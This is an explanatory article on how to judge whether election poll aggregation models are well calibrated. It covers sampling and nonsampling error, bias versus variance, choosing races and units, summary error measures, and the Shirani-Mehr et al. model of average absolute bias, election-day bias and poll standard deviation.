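# How to measure whether a poll aggregation model is well calibrated: absolute bias, election-day error and standard deviation

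## What a poll aggregation model predicts and what calibration means

A poll aggregation model is a statistical model that combines the polls of a race, sometimes with other data, to estimate the vote and how uncertain that estimate is. A race is one contest in one place and year, such as the 2024 Senate election in Ohio; research papers usually call this an "election". News organisations and independent forecasters publish such models for most large American elections and present the output as a chance of winning or a range of likely results.

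Anyone can check the estimate once the votes are counted. The uncertainty is harder to check. A candidate with a 72% chance of winning should still lose 28% of the time, so one defeat proves little. Analysts therefore look at many races. A model is well calibrated if its misses across those races are as large and as frequent as its forecasts implied. To judge how much uncertainty a model should state, analysts also measure the error in the polls themselves. Average absolute bias is the average size, across many races, of the error shared by all polls of a race. Election-day bias is that shared error for polls on election day, after removing any trend over the campaign. The standard deviation measures how widely individual polls scatter.

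Two-party share is one major party's votes divided by the votes of both, and margin is one candidate's percentage minus the other's. A 52–48 result is a share of 52% and a margin of 4 points, and an error of 1 point in share is an error of 2 points in margin. Journalists mostly use margins, while statisticians mostly use shares. Below, "points" means points of share unless the text says margin.

### From polls to a forecast

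FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects American polls, has documented its 2026 model for House and Senate races, and the early steps are typical. The model gives each poll a weight that falls with age, by about 3% a day early in the campaign and 14% a day in the last two weeks. It then corrects for each polling firm's house effect, which is the firm's persistent lean relative to other firms. The share of the measured lean that it removes grows with the number of polls the firm has published, from half at five polls to over 90% at fifty, because a lean in a few polls may be chance. Polls sponsored by campaigns or partisan groups have overstated their own side by about 2 points, so the model shifts them back and roughly halves their weight. It also moves polls of all registered voters towards what a poll of likely voters would show. The polling average is the weighted mean of the corrected polls.

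Other modellers do all of this in one calculation. In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) treated true support in each state as a hidden quantity that follows a random walk, changing by a small random step each day. They modelled every poll as a reading of that day's support plus terms for the firm, the interview method, the type of respondent and a polling error that similar states tend to share. Fitting the model to all the polls at once yields a range of plausible support levels for every state and day, including those without a poll.

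A forecast predicts the election result, which can differ from the current polling average because opinion can change before election day and because even the final polls can be wrong. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's newsletter, calls these two sources of error "drift" and "Election Day error" in the description of its 2026 model. Drift shrinks to zero as the election approaches, but Election Day error remains. Most forecasters of congressional races also use evidence from outside the polls, such as a state's past voting, incumbency and fundraising. Silver Bulletin therefore keeps its simple polling averages separate from its forecasts.

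The forecaster then needs a distribution around the central estimate, which gives a probability for every possible result. FiftyPlusOne produces one by simulating the election 40,000 times, each time adding random errors to the central estimates. Some of these errors shift every race together, and others affect a single race. A candidate's chance of winning is the fraction of simulations in which that candidate comes first. That chance depends heavily on the width of the distribution. In Silver Bulletin's example, a candidate with a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points and 72% if it is 10.

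This is why comparing averages with results, though useful, cannot settle whether a model is well calibrated. After the November 2026 midterms, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared averages from three websites with the vote counts in 27 Senate and governor races. Keeter found that the polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. These findings are about accuracy, because a bare average has no predicted distribution to compare the misses with.

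### Sampling error

The easiest source of uncertainty to calculate comes from asking some voters instead of all of them. Under simple random sampling every voter has the same chance of selection, and the share *p* that a poll of *n* people finds has a standard deviation of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

In a close race *p* is about 0.5. With 800 respondents the formula gives √(0.25/800) = 0.0177, or about 1.8 points. Roughly two thirds of such polls would land within 1.8 points of the truth and 95% within 3.5 points, which is the "±3.5" that news reports print. The error on the margin between the two candidates is twice as large, so a 4-point lead in a poll of 800 people is compatible with a tie. To halve the error, a pollster has to interview four times as many people, or 3,200. For two-party share, *n* counts only the respondents who picked one of the two major candidates.

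Real polls rarely meet even the formula's sampling conditions. Pollsters weight their respondents so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education, and unequal weights add noise. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues noted in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, an analysis of 4,221 state polls, that most firms ignore the weights when they compute a margin of error, and that for some leading polls the standard deviation should be 30% larger. That would raise a standard deviation of 1.8 points to about 2.3.

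### Errors outside the formula

Simple random sampling also assumes that the pollster can reach every voter, that everyone responds, that they answer truthfully, and that they will not change their vote. Each of these assumptions fails to some degree.

The sampling frame is the list or method a pollster uses to draw people. A telephone poll misses people without telephones, and any frame of adults includes many who will not vote. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) describes a further problem with online polls that let volunteers sign up. Bogus respondents, some of them automated and some of them people who want the payment, get into the sample and distort the estimates, particularly for young and Hispanic adults.

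Nonresponse biases a poll when the people who decline differ politically from those who answer. More than nine in ten people decline, and weighting by age or education cannot correct a difference within an age or education group. Chooi (2026) found a correlation of only −0.003 between being a Trump voter and being in the sample of the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. Even this correlation cut the effective sample size by more than 99% in the largest states, so a truly random sample less than a hundredth as large would have been as accurate. Larger samples fell further outside their conventional margins of error, because adding interviews shrinks the margin but not the bias.

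Turnout is even harder to predict. Pollsters must guess which respondents will vote, and Dimock points out that people predict their own behaviour badly and tend to report what they hope to do. Most firms use similar screening questions for likely voters, so a surprise in turnout throws all of them off in the same direction. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculated that Democrats beat their polling averages in the 2026 midterms by 3.5 points of margin on average, and attributed most of the miss to likely-voter models. His own survey had reached a politically representative set of people: respondents who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, compared with about 5 points among those who actually voted in 2026. Morris concedes that this check would miss Trump voters who switched to the Democrats and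 also avoided surveys. Keeter adds that Democratic supporters were more willing to take surveys in 2026, which on its own would have led polls to overstate the Democratic lead, but they understated it.

Misunderstanding and misreporting are probably smaller problems in election polls, where the question is simple. Still, the order or wording of questions can change answers, respondents may read a question differently from how the pollster intended, and some supporters of a polarising candidate may not admit their support. Voters can also change their minds after the interview. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) distinguishes late events, which can change intentions after a poll ends, from cases where respondents sincerely mispredicted what they would do.

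### Bias and variance

Statisticians sort these errors by what happens when many polls share them. Variance is the scatter of polls around their own centre. Bias is the distance from that centre to the truth. For one poll the expected squared error is the sum of the two:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

In a hypothetical race, the Democrat loses with 49.5% of the two-party vote. Twenty firms each interview 800 people, and all make the same mistake about turnout, which adds 2 points to the Democrat's share in every poll. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated a bias of about this size for Senate and governor races. The polls scatter around 51.5% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 49.7% and 53.3%, and about 16 of the 20 show the Democrat ahead. The typical error of a single poll is √(2² + 1.8²), or 2.7 points.

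Averaging the twenty polls divides the scatter by √20, to 0.4 points. The average will therefore be very close to 51.5, but its typical error is still 2.0 points. With a hundred polls, the scatter falls below 0.2 and the typical error is still 2.0. A forecaster who counted only sampling error would put the lead at nearly four standard deviations and give the Democrat a better than 99.9% chance of winning a race the Democrat lost. AAPOR notes that aggregation reduces random error, but that biases shared across polls can skew the result and inflate confidence.

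A forecaster also can't get round this by multiplying the reported margin of error by a fixed number, because the right multiplier depends on the sample size. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues summarised their results by saying that actual errors were about twice what the reported margins implied, and many people have since used that figure as a rule. With a 2-point bias, the typical error is 1.5 times the sampling error in a poll of 800 and 2.5 times in a poll of 3,200. Andrew Gelman, a coauthor of the paper, agreed in the comments on a post in the blog series *Survey Statistics* that the factor of two was a convenient summary but a poor general principle.

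### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

A forecaster does not know the bias of a race in advance, only that there will probably be one, and should widen the forecast distribution to allow for it. Checking calibration tests whether the distribution was widened by the right amount. Over many races, results should fall inside the 80% intervals about 80% of the time, and candidates given a 70% chance should win about 70% of the time.

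*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as the statistical consistency between predicted distributions and observations, so it depends on both forecasts and results. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are, and an analyst can measure it before anyone votes. Accuracy, in the ordinary sense, is how close the central estimates are to the results, regardless of the uncertainty in the forecast.

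Three imaginary forecasters, each covering the same 100 races, show how a forecaster can have one of these properties and lack another. Ada's central estimates are excellent, but she is far too confident in them. Ben ignores the polls and issues the same forecast for every race, centred on 50% and as wide as the historical spread of results. Cora's estimates are a little worse than Ada's, but she judges their accuracy correctly. Suppose the errors of all three follow a bell curve centred on zero.

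| Forecaster | Standard deviation of actual errors | Standard deviation the forecaster predicts | 80% interval | Results inside it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | ±0.6 points | about 33 |
| Ben | 8 points | 8 points | ±10.3 points | about 80 |
| Cora | 2 points | 2 points | ±2.6 points | about 80 |

Ada is the most accurate of the three and the only one who is badly calibrated. When she estimates a Democrat's vote share at 51%, she announces a 98% chance of victory, but her record supports only about 75%. Cora announces 69% for the same estimate, which is well calibrated. Ben announces 50% in every race in the country. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help distinguish a safe seat from a close one.

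Ada's fault is also much easier to fix. If she triples her predicted standard deviation, her forecasts become calibrated and are sharper than Cora's. Ben cannot narrow his intervals without losing coverage, because he lacks the information to justify narrower ones. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, an ideal forecaster and one who, like Ben, always issued the long-run distribution both passed the standard graphical check of calibration.

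The same simulation included a forecaster whose every forecast was wrong, at random either too high, too low or too wide. These errors offset one another, so the pooled check found almost no problem. A poll aggregation model could similarly be overconfident in heavily polled races and too cautious in the rest, so a good overall figure does not show that it is well calibrated for each kind of race. Heidemanns and colleagues wanted to avoid both faults in their 2020 model. They wrote that a 95% interval of 51% to 52% for Biden in Florida would have shown unwarranted precision, and that an interval of 40% to 60% would have shown unwarranted uncertainty.

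### Two meanings of "standard deviation"

"Standard deviation" refers to two different quantities here. The poll standard deviation measures how widely individual polls of a race scatter around their common centre, which may itself be biased. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues mean this when they report an average standard deviation across races. Calibration concerns the predicted standard deviation, which is the spread that a model gives for its own forecast error before the result is known.

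In the twenty-poll race above, the poll standard deviation is 1.8 points. The predicted standard deviation has to account for the 0.4 points of scatter left in the average, a bias of unknown size and direction, and any late movement in opinion. Adding polls makes the poll standard deviation easier to estimate but doesn't reduce it. Adding polls does reduce the predicted standard deviation, but only down to a floor set by the bias. Close agreement among polls is little evidence of how large that bias is. AAPOR found that the spread between polls was unusually low in 2024, yet polls in the last two weeks of the campaign still overstated Democratic margins by an average of 2.7 points.

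## Recording the errors: races, dates, units and results

Checking a model's calibration starts with a table of its errors. Each row covers one race and lists the forecast, its predicted standard deviation, the chance of winning, the result and the signed error, which is the forecast minus the result. Filling in the rows takes several decisions. An analyst who makes them after the election can easily favor the model without meaning to, so it is best to write the rules down before anyone votes.

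### Saving the forecast

Forecasters update their models daily and sometimes correct them after the election, so the analyst should save every race's forecast on a date fixed in advance, such as the morning of election day, and score that copy. It has to include both the central estimate and the stated uncertainty. A second copy from a month earlier is also useful, because a good model's stated uncertainty and its errors should both have been larger then.

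Forecasters sometimes correct their forecasts after an election. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) applied a model of disease spread to polls and forecast the 2018 Senate and governor races on 5 November, the day before the election. The researchers later found typing errors in their polling data and reran the model, but they printed both sets of forecasts. The two versions favoured the same candidate in every state. The original forecasts are the ones to score for calibration, because the researchers published only those before they knew the results. If a saved figure disagrees with what newspapers quoted before the election, it probably comes from a later version.

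### Choosing the races

The simplest rule is to include every race the forecaster published a forecast for. An analyst who cares mainly about close contests can use a list that someone else made before the election. The choice matters because some races are much harder to predict than others. AAPOR found that presidential polls in 2024 missed the margin by an average of 2.3 points in the seven swing states and 4.3 points in the other states.

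An evaluation should not drop races after the results are in. In *how our polls did in 2024*, Public Policy Polling wrote that most of its error came from the Maryland, New Jersey and Texas Senate races, which it described as barely competitive, and that it missed the other nine contests by an average of only 1.6 points. That description may be fair, but the firm singled out those races after it knew the results, and any pollster's average error would fall without its three worst races.

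Missing races can distort a comparison even when the list is fair. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) ranked five pollsters for Newsweek by their final polls in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. To qualify, a firm needed final polls in at least four of the six. The table shows the size of each miss, in points of margin, for four of the firms.

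| Firm | Alaska | Iowa | Kansas | Maine | Ohio | Texas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.10 |
| AtlasIntel | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 2.42 |
| YouGov | – | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 3.98 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 | – | 3.2 | – | 4.88 |

The fifth firm, Emerson, came last with an average of 7.15 over four races, one of which was Texas.

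Every firm in the table that polled Texas had its largest error there. YouGov's average error would have been 2.95 if it had skipped Texas, as InsiderAdvantage did. On the four races that InsiderAdvantage polled, AtlasIntel averages 1.35 and the Times 1.83, so AtlasIntel overtakes the Times for first place. InsiderAdvantage stays well behind both, but its Kansas poll ended on 14 October and the Times poll there ended on 1 November, so InsiderAdvantage's 6.5-point error in Kansas also includes any movement in the last weeks of the campaign.

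The list of six toss-ups also excludes some of the year's largest misses. Morris found that polls underestimated the Democrat by almost 10 points in Georgia's Senate race and by about 9 in North Carolina's, and neither was a toss-up. An analyst can check how these exclusions affect a model's score by recomputing the average with the excluded races added back. If the average changes much, the score depends partly on the choice of races.

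When some firms haven't polled every race, one fix is to compare them using only the races they all polled. Another is to score each firm against others in the same race, as "Advanced Plus-Minus" does in Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*. That score also adjusts for how hard each race is to poll.

A few races need their own rules. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) left out California's Senate races of 2016 and 2018, in which both candidates were Democrats. When a race went to a run-off, the paper scored the forecast against the run-off result, except in Georgia in 2022, where it used the November margin. Either result is defensible, but the analyst has to choose one before seeing which gives the smaller error.

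### Waiting for the count

States take weeks to produce final results. *It's official* (Tagami, 2026) reported Georgia's certification of the 3 November vote more than two weeks after the election, and Yost's *2024 Pennsylvania Polling* gives 4 December as the date Pennsylvania certified its 2024 result. AAPOR (2024) advised journalists to wait until officials had counted every vote before judging the polls.

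Early counts can mislead because late-counted votes often lean differently from the rest. On 5 November 2026 the Democrats led the national House vote by about 12 points, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). Two weeks later Montanaro and Conley (2026), in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, put the lead at 14. The final polling average was close to 9 points, so the apparent polling error grew from about 3 points to about 5.

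People who want to measure polling errors on the first day use projected results. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, relied on a projected House margin of 13 points. He also reported that AtlasIntel had ranked itself first among national pollsters by comparing its last poll, a 14.1-point lead, with its own projection of 13.8. The counted margin did reach about 14 points, but a firm's own projection is still a poor benchmark for its polls, because the same mistaken assumption could affect both.

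State races have the same problem. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares RealClearPolling's averages with the Associated Press count at 2 p.m. the day after the election. In Georgia's Senate race, that count was 59% to 41% in whole percentages, which gives an 18-point margin and a miss of 9.4 points. The vote totals on AJC's *Georgia U.S. Senate Election Results 2026 Live Vote Counts* (2026), with 87% of the expected vote counted, give a margin of 17.5 points and a miss of 8.9. Alaska's and Mississippi's Senate races were still undecided that morning, so a list made that day could not include them.

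In the races that Stevenson covered both times, the later count made little difference. The Texas Senate margin was 12.1 points on both 4 and 24 November, and Iowa's went from 4.1 to 4.2. The early figures for those two states were good enough, but nobody could have known that on 4 November. Stevenson also picked the races on the day-after list because the misses were large, which no later count would fix. Six of those misses average 8.7 points, against the 3.5 that Morris found across all races with nearly complete counts.

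An analyst who cannot wait for certification can follow Morris and use only races with at least 95% of the vote reported. ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* similarly put off judging the national polls while California was still counting. A 95% cutoff leaves out the states that count most slowly, so the analyst should recalculate the errors once every state has certified.

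### Margin or two-party share

Margins are easy to read because the sign shows who won, but shares suit statistical models better because the formula for sampling error applies to a share. Martin, Traugott and Kennedy (*A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy*, 2005) trace both ways of scoring a poll to the statistician Frederick Mosteller, who listed eight measures of error after the polls picked the wrong winner of the 1948 presidential election. One measure averages the absolute errors in the candidates' percentages, and another is the absolute error in the margin. With two candidates and no undecided voters, the first is half the second.

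The analyst can record errors in points of vote share or points of margin, as long as everything uses the same unit. A standard deviation of 3 points of share equals 6 points of margin, so comparing margin errors with the 3-point figure makes a well-calibrated model look far too confident. If a model's errors are about twice or half the size it predicted, the units are the first thing to check.

A margin can also be raw or two-party, meaning that the two candidates' percentages are rescaled to add up to 100. In the 2026 Senate race in North Carolina, the Democrat led by 52.8% to 41.8% in RealClearPolling's last average and by 58.7% to 39.1% in the day-after count. The raw margins are 11.0 and 19.6, a miss of 8.6 points. The two-party margins are 11.6 and 20.0, a miss of 8.4. The two misses are close because few voters were undecided or backed anyone else.

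### Undecided voters and third parties

When many voters are undecided, a poll's raw margin can be far off even if the ratio between the candidates is right. Martin and colleagues imagine a race that the Republican wins 60% to 40%. If a poll shows 30% to 20%, with half the respondents undecided, its raw margin is 10 points too small. With a tenth undecided, the same ratio gives 54% to 36%, and the raw margin is 2 points too small. Dropping the undecided respondents, or dividing them in proportion to the candidates' support, removes both errors. Dividing them equally leaves the raw margin unchanged. Some analysts give them all to the challenger when an incumbent is running.

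Martin and colleagues lean towards the proportional rule, because experiments show that offering respondents a "no opinion" option changes how many choose it but not the ratio among those who pick a side. They also ask for more evidence on whether that holds in election polls. If undecided voters mostly choose one candidate, the proportional rule counts their late decisions as polling error. An analyst should apply the same rule to everything in the table. Most models forecast a final vote with nobody undecided, so comparing a model with a raw polling average puts the average at a disadvantage.

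Their own measure avoids the choice between dropping undecided voters and leaving them in. If *r* and *d* are the Republican's and the Democrat's percentages in the poll, and *R* and *D* are their votes, the measure is

*A* = ln[ (*r*/*d*) / (*R*/*D*) ].

A value of zero means that the poll got the ratio right, and a positive value means that it overstated the Republican's support relative to the Democrat's. Undecided respondents cancel out of *r*/*d*. In a poll of the 2002 race for governor of Alabama, the Republican led by 45% to 39% with 16% undecided, and he won with 50.1% of the two-party vote. The poll's odds were 1.154 and the election's were 1.005, so *A* was 0.138. Sampling error could produce a value of up to 0.143 in a poll of that size, so the error could have been due to chance. In a close race, *A* is about four times the error in two-party share, which here was 3.5 points.

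Analyses of American state races usually ignore third parties and rescale the shares of the two main candidates. AAPOR did this, and where an independent faced one major-party candidate, it put the independent in the other party's place, as with Dan Osborn in Nebraska and Bernie Sanders in Vermont. The method gets worse as the third candidate gets stronger, because the two-party figures leave out that candidate's vote and the error in it. A 2-point error also matters much more for a candidate on 4% than for one on 50%. *A New Multinomial Accuracy Measure for Polling Bias* extends the odds measure to races with several serious candidates. If a table of American races has only one or two such contests, it is simpler to mark them and compute the averages with and without them.

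### A baseline to compare with

An average miss of 3 points can be good in one year and poor in another. Comparing the model with a baseline, a crude forecast that anyone could make, helps show which. The plain average of the final polls is a good baseline for state races because it also separates the polls' error from the error the model added. The previous election's result is easier to obtain, but it is so easy to beat that beating it proves little.

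The baseline error has to be calculated by the same rules as the model's error, so a published figure can't be used. For Senate polls in 2024, AAPOR reports an average error of 3.3 points and Silver Bulletin reports 4.1. AAPOR used polls from the last two weeks and Silver Bulletin used polls from the last three, and they weighted the polls differently. A model with an average error of 3.7 points would look worse than the polls if compared with AAPOR's figure and better if compared with Silver Bulletin's.

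### Three summaries of the errors

The following example is invented. A model forecast eight races, and once the states had certified their results an analyst recorded these errors, where a minus sign means that the forecast understated the Democrat:

| Race | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in margin | −3 | −3 | +1 | −5 | −4 | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| Error in two-party share | −1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −3 |

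Write *e* for the signed error in a race and *n* for the number of races. The three standard summaries are:

- signed mean error = Σ*e* / *n*
- average absolute error = Σ|*e*| / *n*
- root mean square error = √( Σ*e*² / *n* )

The eight margin errors add up to −20, so the mean signed error is −2.5. Their absolute values add up to 26, so the mean absolute error is 3.25. Their squares add up to 104, so the root-mean-square error is the square root of 104/8, or 3.6. In two-party share, these three measures are half as large, at −1.25, 1.6 and 1.8.

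The signed mean shows whether the model leaned towards one party, but large misses in opposite directions cancel. AtlasIntel overstated the Democrat in four of Newsweek's six races and understated the Democrat in two, so its signed mean is only +0.3 although its typical miss was 2.4 points. YouGov understated the Democrat in all five of its races, so its signed mean of −3.98 is the same size as its average absolute error.

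The average absolute error has the opposite weakness, since it does not show the direction of the misses. By AAPOR's figures, Senate polls missed by an average of 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.3 in 2024, but the signed means were −1.2 and +2.4. The 2022 misses were larger but mostly offset one another, while the 2024 misses tended to favour the Democrats. Errors in a shared direction are more dangerous for anyone forecasting control of the Senate.

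Squaring gives extra weight to the races with the largest errors. In the example, race 8 accounts for 36 of the 104 in total squared error, over a third. Across AAPOR's 611 polls from 2024, the root mean square error was 4.7 points and the average absolute error was 3.3. A single New Hampshire poll that missed by 25.6 points contributed about a twentieth of the squared error. An analyst who sees a wide gap between the two measures should look for a few races with large errors before concluding that the model was poor everywhere.

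The root mean square error is the right figure to compare with a predicted standard deviation when checking calibration, because both are based on squared errors. The average absolute error is smaller unless every miss is the same size. For errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.8 times the root mean square error. A perfectly calibrated model that predicted a standard deviation of 5 points would therefore have an average absolute error of about 4, and an analyst who compared the two would wrongly conclude that its predicted standard deviation was too large.

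Counting how often the leader won is much less useful than recording the error on the margin. In 2024 the leader won in 96% of AAPOR's polls for governor and 30% of its national presidential polls, yet the governor polls missed the margin by 5.0 points on average and the presidential ones by 2.6. The leader won less often in the presidential polls because that race was closer.

### Single polls and averages of polls

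An analyst can average the absolute errors of a race's polls, or average the polls first and then take the absolute error of that average. The second figure is never larger than the first, and it is smaller when some polls missed in opposite directions. In Georgia in 2024, AAPOR's 23 presidential polls missed by 1.2 points on average, but their average was off by only 0.6 because the errors partly cancelled. In Florida, all ten polls missed in the same direction, so both figures were 6.4 points.

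Luck also has a large effect on scores for single polls. The Times/Siena polls in Newsweek's ranking had reported margins of error between 3.4 and 5 points, and the margin of error on a candidate's lead is twice that. Sampling error alone should have produced an average miss of about 3.6 points. The actual average was 2.10, so the Times benefited from luck as well as skill, and its 0.32-point advantage over AtlasIntel is almost meaningless.

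*Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) defines a race's bias as the mean over that race's polls, then averages the size of the bias across races. A model's errors should likewise be recorded with one row per race, however many polls went into the forecast. Otherwise the most heavily polled states dominate the score. In AAPOR's data for the final two weeks, 190 of the 291 state presidential polls came from the seven swing states.

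When an analyst needs single polls, for instance to measure their scatter, duplicates can distort the result. Pollsters often publish several versions of one poll, with and without minor candidates or with different turnout assumptions. AAPOR's file for 2024 held 5,855 published results from 3,575 separate polls of a race. AAPOR gave each version an equal fraction of one poll's weight, so that publishing the same interviews several ways did not give a firm extra weight.

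## Estimating bias and standard deviation race by race

A table of polling errors for each race doesn't separate bias from noise. If two polls of a Senate race average 2 points too high for the Republican, the miss could be mostly bias or mostly bad luck in sampling. In 2018 Shirani-Mehr and colleagues published a method that separates the two by analysing hundreds of races together. They defined average absolute bias, its election-day version and the average standard deviation of the polls, and later studies of polling error have built on their model.

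### The polls and their raw errors

The researchers used 4,221 polls of 608 state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had collected all but 67 of the polls. Each poll is dated by its last day of interviewing, which fell in the last three weeks of the campaign. The researchers left out House races because pollsters survey only a small, unrepresentative set of them. They calculated each poll's error by subtracting the Republican's share of the two-party vote from the Republican's share of two-party support in the poll, so a positive error means that the poll overstated the Republican's support.

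The errors centred on zero for all three offices, so the polls did not lean towards either party over the whole period. But their root mean square error was 3.5 points, about twice the 1.8 points that sampling error alone would produce in a poll of 800 people. The table gives the figures for each office, with "President" meaning the presidential race in a single state.

| | Senate | Governor | President |
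|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Root mean square error, in points | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Results inside the polls' 95% intervals | 73% | 74% | 88% |

For the last row, the researchers drew the usual 95% interval around each poll and counted how often the result fell inside it. The result fell outside the interval for more than a quarter of the Senate and governor polls, when the expected rate is one in twenty. The percentages follow almost directly from the root mean square errors. For example, a typical interval for a presidential poll extends 3.9 points either side of the estimate, and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points stay within 3.9 points 88% of the time.

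Adding newer polls makes little difference. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025, including House polls, with the election results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error. The share is 21% across the three offices in the table.

It isn't clear why the presidential polls did better. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that turnout is easier to predict in presidential years, and that pollsters may spend more on polls that get more attention.

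To see whether these errors came from scatter or from bias, the researchers averaged the polls in each race and measured how far each average was from the result. They compared these errors with those of simulated polls that had no bias but twice the variance of a random sample. The real averages were much further from the results, especially in Senate and governor races. The extra scatter could not explain the misses, so the polls in a race must have shared an error.

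### The model

The model describes each poll *i* of race *r* with three equations:

*y*ᵢ ~ Normal( *p*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢ² )

logit( *p*ᵢ ) = logit( *v*ᵣ ) + *α*ᵣ + *β*ᵣ*t*ᵢ

*σ*ᵢ² = *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ + *τ*ᵣ²

Four of these quantities are data. *Survey Statistics* illustrates them with a poll of Tennessee's 2012 presidential race. The poll ended on 19 October, 18 days before the election, so *t* = 18. Of its *n* = 609 respondents, *y* = 63.4% supported the Republican, who won *v* = 60.4% of the vote. The poll was 3 points too high, and the model has to divide that error between bias and chance.

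The first equation treats the poll's result as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve's centre, *p*, would be the average result if many firms polled this race on that day. Its standard deviation, *σ*, is how far a single poll typically falls from *p*.

The second equation links the centre to the result. The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, ln( *p*/(1 − *p*) ). In a close race, a change of 0.04 on this scale is worth about 1 point. *α* is the error that polls would have on election day, when *t* is zero. Like the measure *A* of Martin, Traugott and Kennedy, it compares the odds in the polls with the odds in the vote, but for a whole race instead of a single poll. *β* is the constant amount by which the error changes for each day before the election. If *β* is positive, earlier polls showed more support for the Republican than later ones. Either a shift of voters towards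 the Democrat or a change in the polls themselves could cause this, and the equation can't separate them.

Using logits keeps *p* between 0 and 100%, whereas a straight line in points could go outside that range. The disadvantage is that the same *α* is fewer points in a lopsided race. An *α* of 0.1 is 2.5 points if the result is close to 50%, and 2.1 points if it is 30%. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, criticise the model for this, since a forecaster who wants to correct current polls for past bias doesn't yet know the result.

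The third equation gives the variance of a single poll as the sum of two parts. The first is the sampling variance from the usual formula. The second, *τ*², is any extra variance among polls of this race, which can arise, for instance, because firms weight their samples differently. Increasing the sample size does not reduce *τ*². If *τ* is 2 points, increasing the sample from 800 to 3,200 people lowers a poll's standard deviation only from 2.7 points to 2.2, while sampling error alone would fall from 1.8 to 0.9.

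The model has no term for the firm that took the poll, so house effects count as variance. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that the split between bias and variance therefore depends partly on which terms the analyst includes in the second equation.

### Borrowing information from other races

The average race in the data has seven polls, and some have only one or two. These are too few polls to estimate *α*, *β* and *τ* for each race separately. A single poll that is 3 points too high could come from a race with a large bias or from an unbiased race with an unlucky sample.

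The researchers therefore assumed that races for the same office are somewhat alike. They treated each race's *α* as a draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, and estimated *μ* and *s* from all the races together. They treated each race's *β* as a draw from a second bell curve. They gave *τ*² a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, because a variance cannot be negative. They fitted Senate, governor and presidential races separately.

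Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Multilevel linear models*, a chapter of the Gelman and Hill textbook that the researchers cite for this step, explains it with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle had the highest county average, but only two of its houses were measured. Using each county's own average makes counties with small samples look extreme, while giving every county the state average would hide the differences that the radon researchers wanted to find. Partial pooling uses a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the county's own average as the number of houses measured there grows.

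Partial pooling also moves an estimate more when the true differences between groups are small. *Hierarchical Gaussian Models*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a study of SAT coaching in eight schools. One school's students appeared to gain 28 points, but the standard error was 15 and the schools did not seem to differ much, so partial pooling cuts the estimate to about 9. It usually changes estimates of poll bias much less, because bias varies a great deal between races.

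### The three measures

The fitted model gives estimates of the bias, election-day bias and standard deviation for each race. The three measures are the averages of these estimates over all *k* races.

The bias of race *r* is the average gap, in points, between the centre of its polls and the result:

*b*ᵣ = average of ( *p*ᵢ − *v*ᵣ ) over the polls of race *r*

average absolute bias = Σ|*b*ᵣ| / *k*

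For election-day bias, the analyst sets *t* to zero, so that *β* drops out, and converts the answer back into a share *q*:

logit( *q*ᵣ ) = logit( *v*ᵣ ) + *α*ᵣ

average absolute election-day bias = Σ|*q*ᵣ − *v*ᵣ| / *k*

The standard deviation of race *r* is the average of *σ* over its polls, which the analyst then averages over the races:

*σ*ᵣ = average of *σ*ᵢ over the polls of race *r*

average poll standard deviation = Σ*σ*ᵣ / *k*

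The bias formula uses the estimated centre *p* rather than the published poll results *y*, which still contain noise. The analyst averages within each race before taking the absolute value, and every race counts equally, however many polls it has.

All three measures depend on the election result, *v*. The standard deviation depends on it slightly, because the sampling variance uses *p*, which the model computes from *v*.

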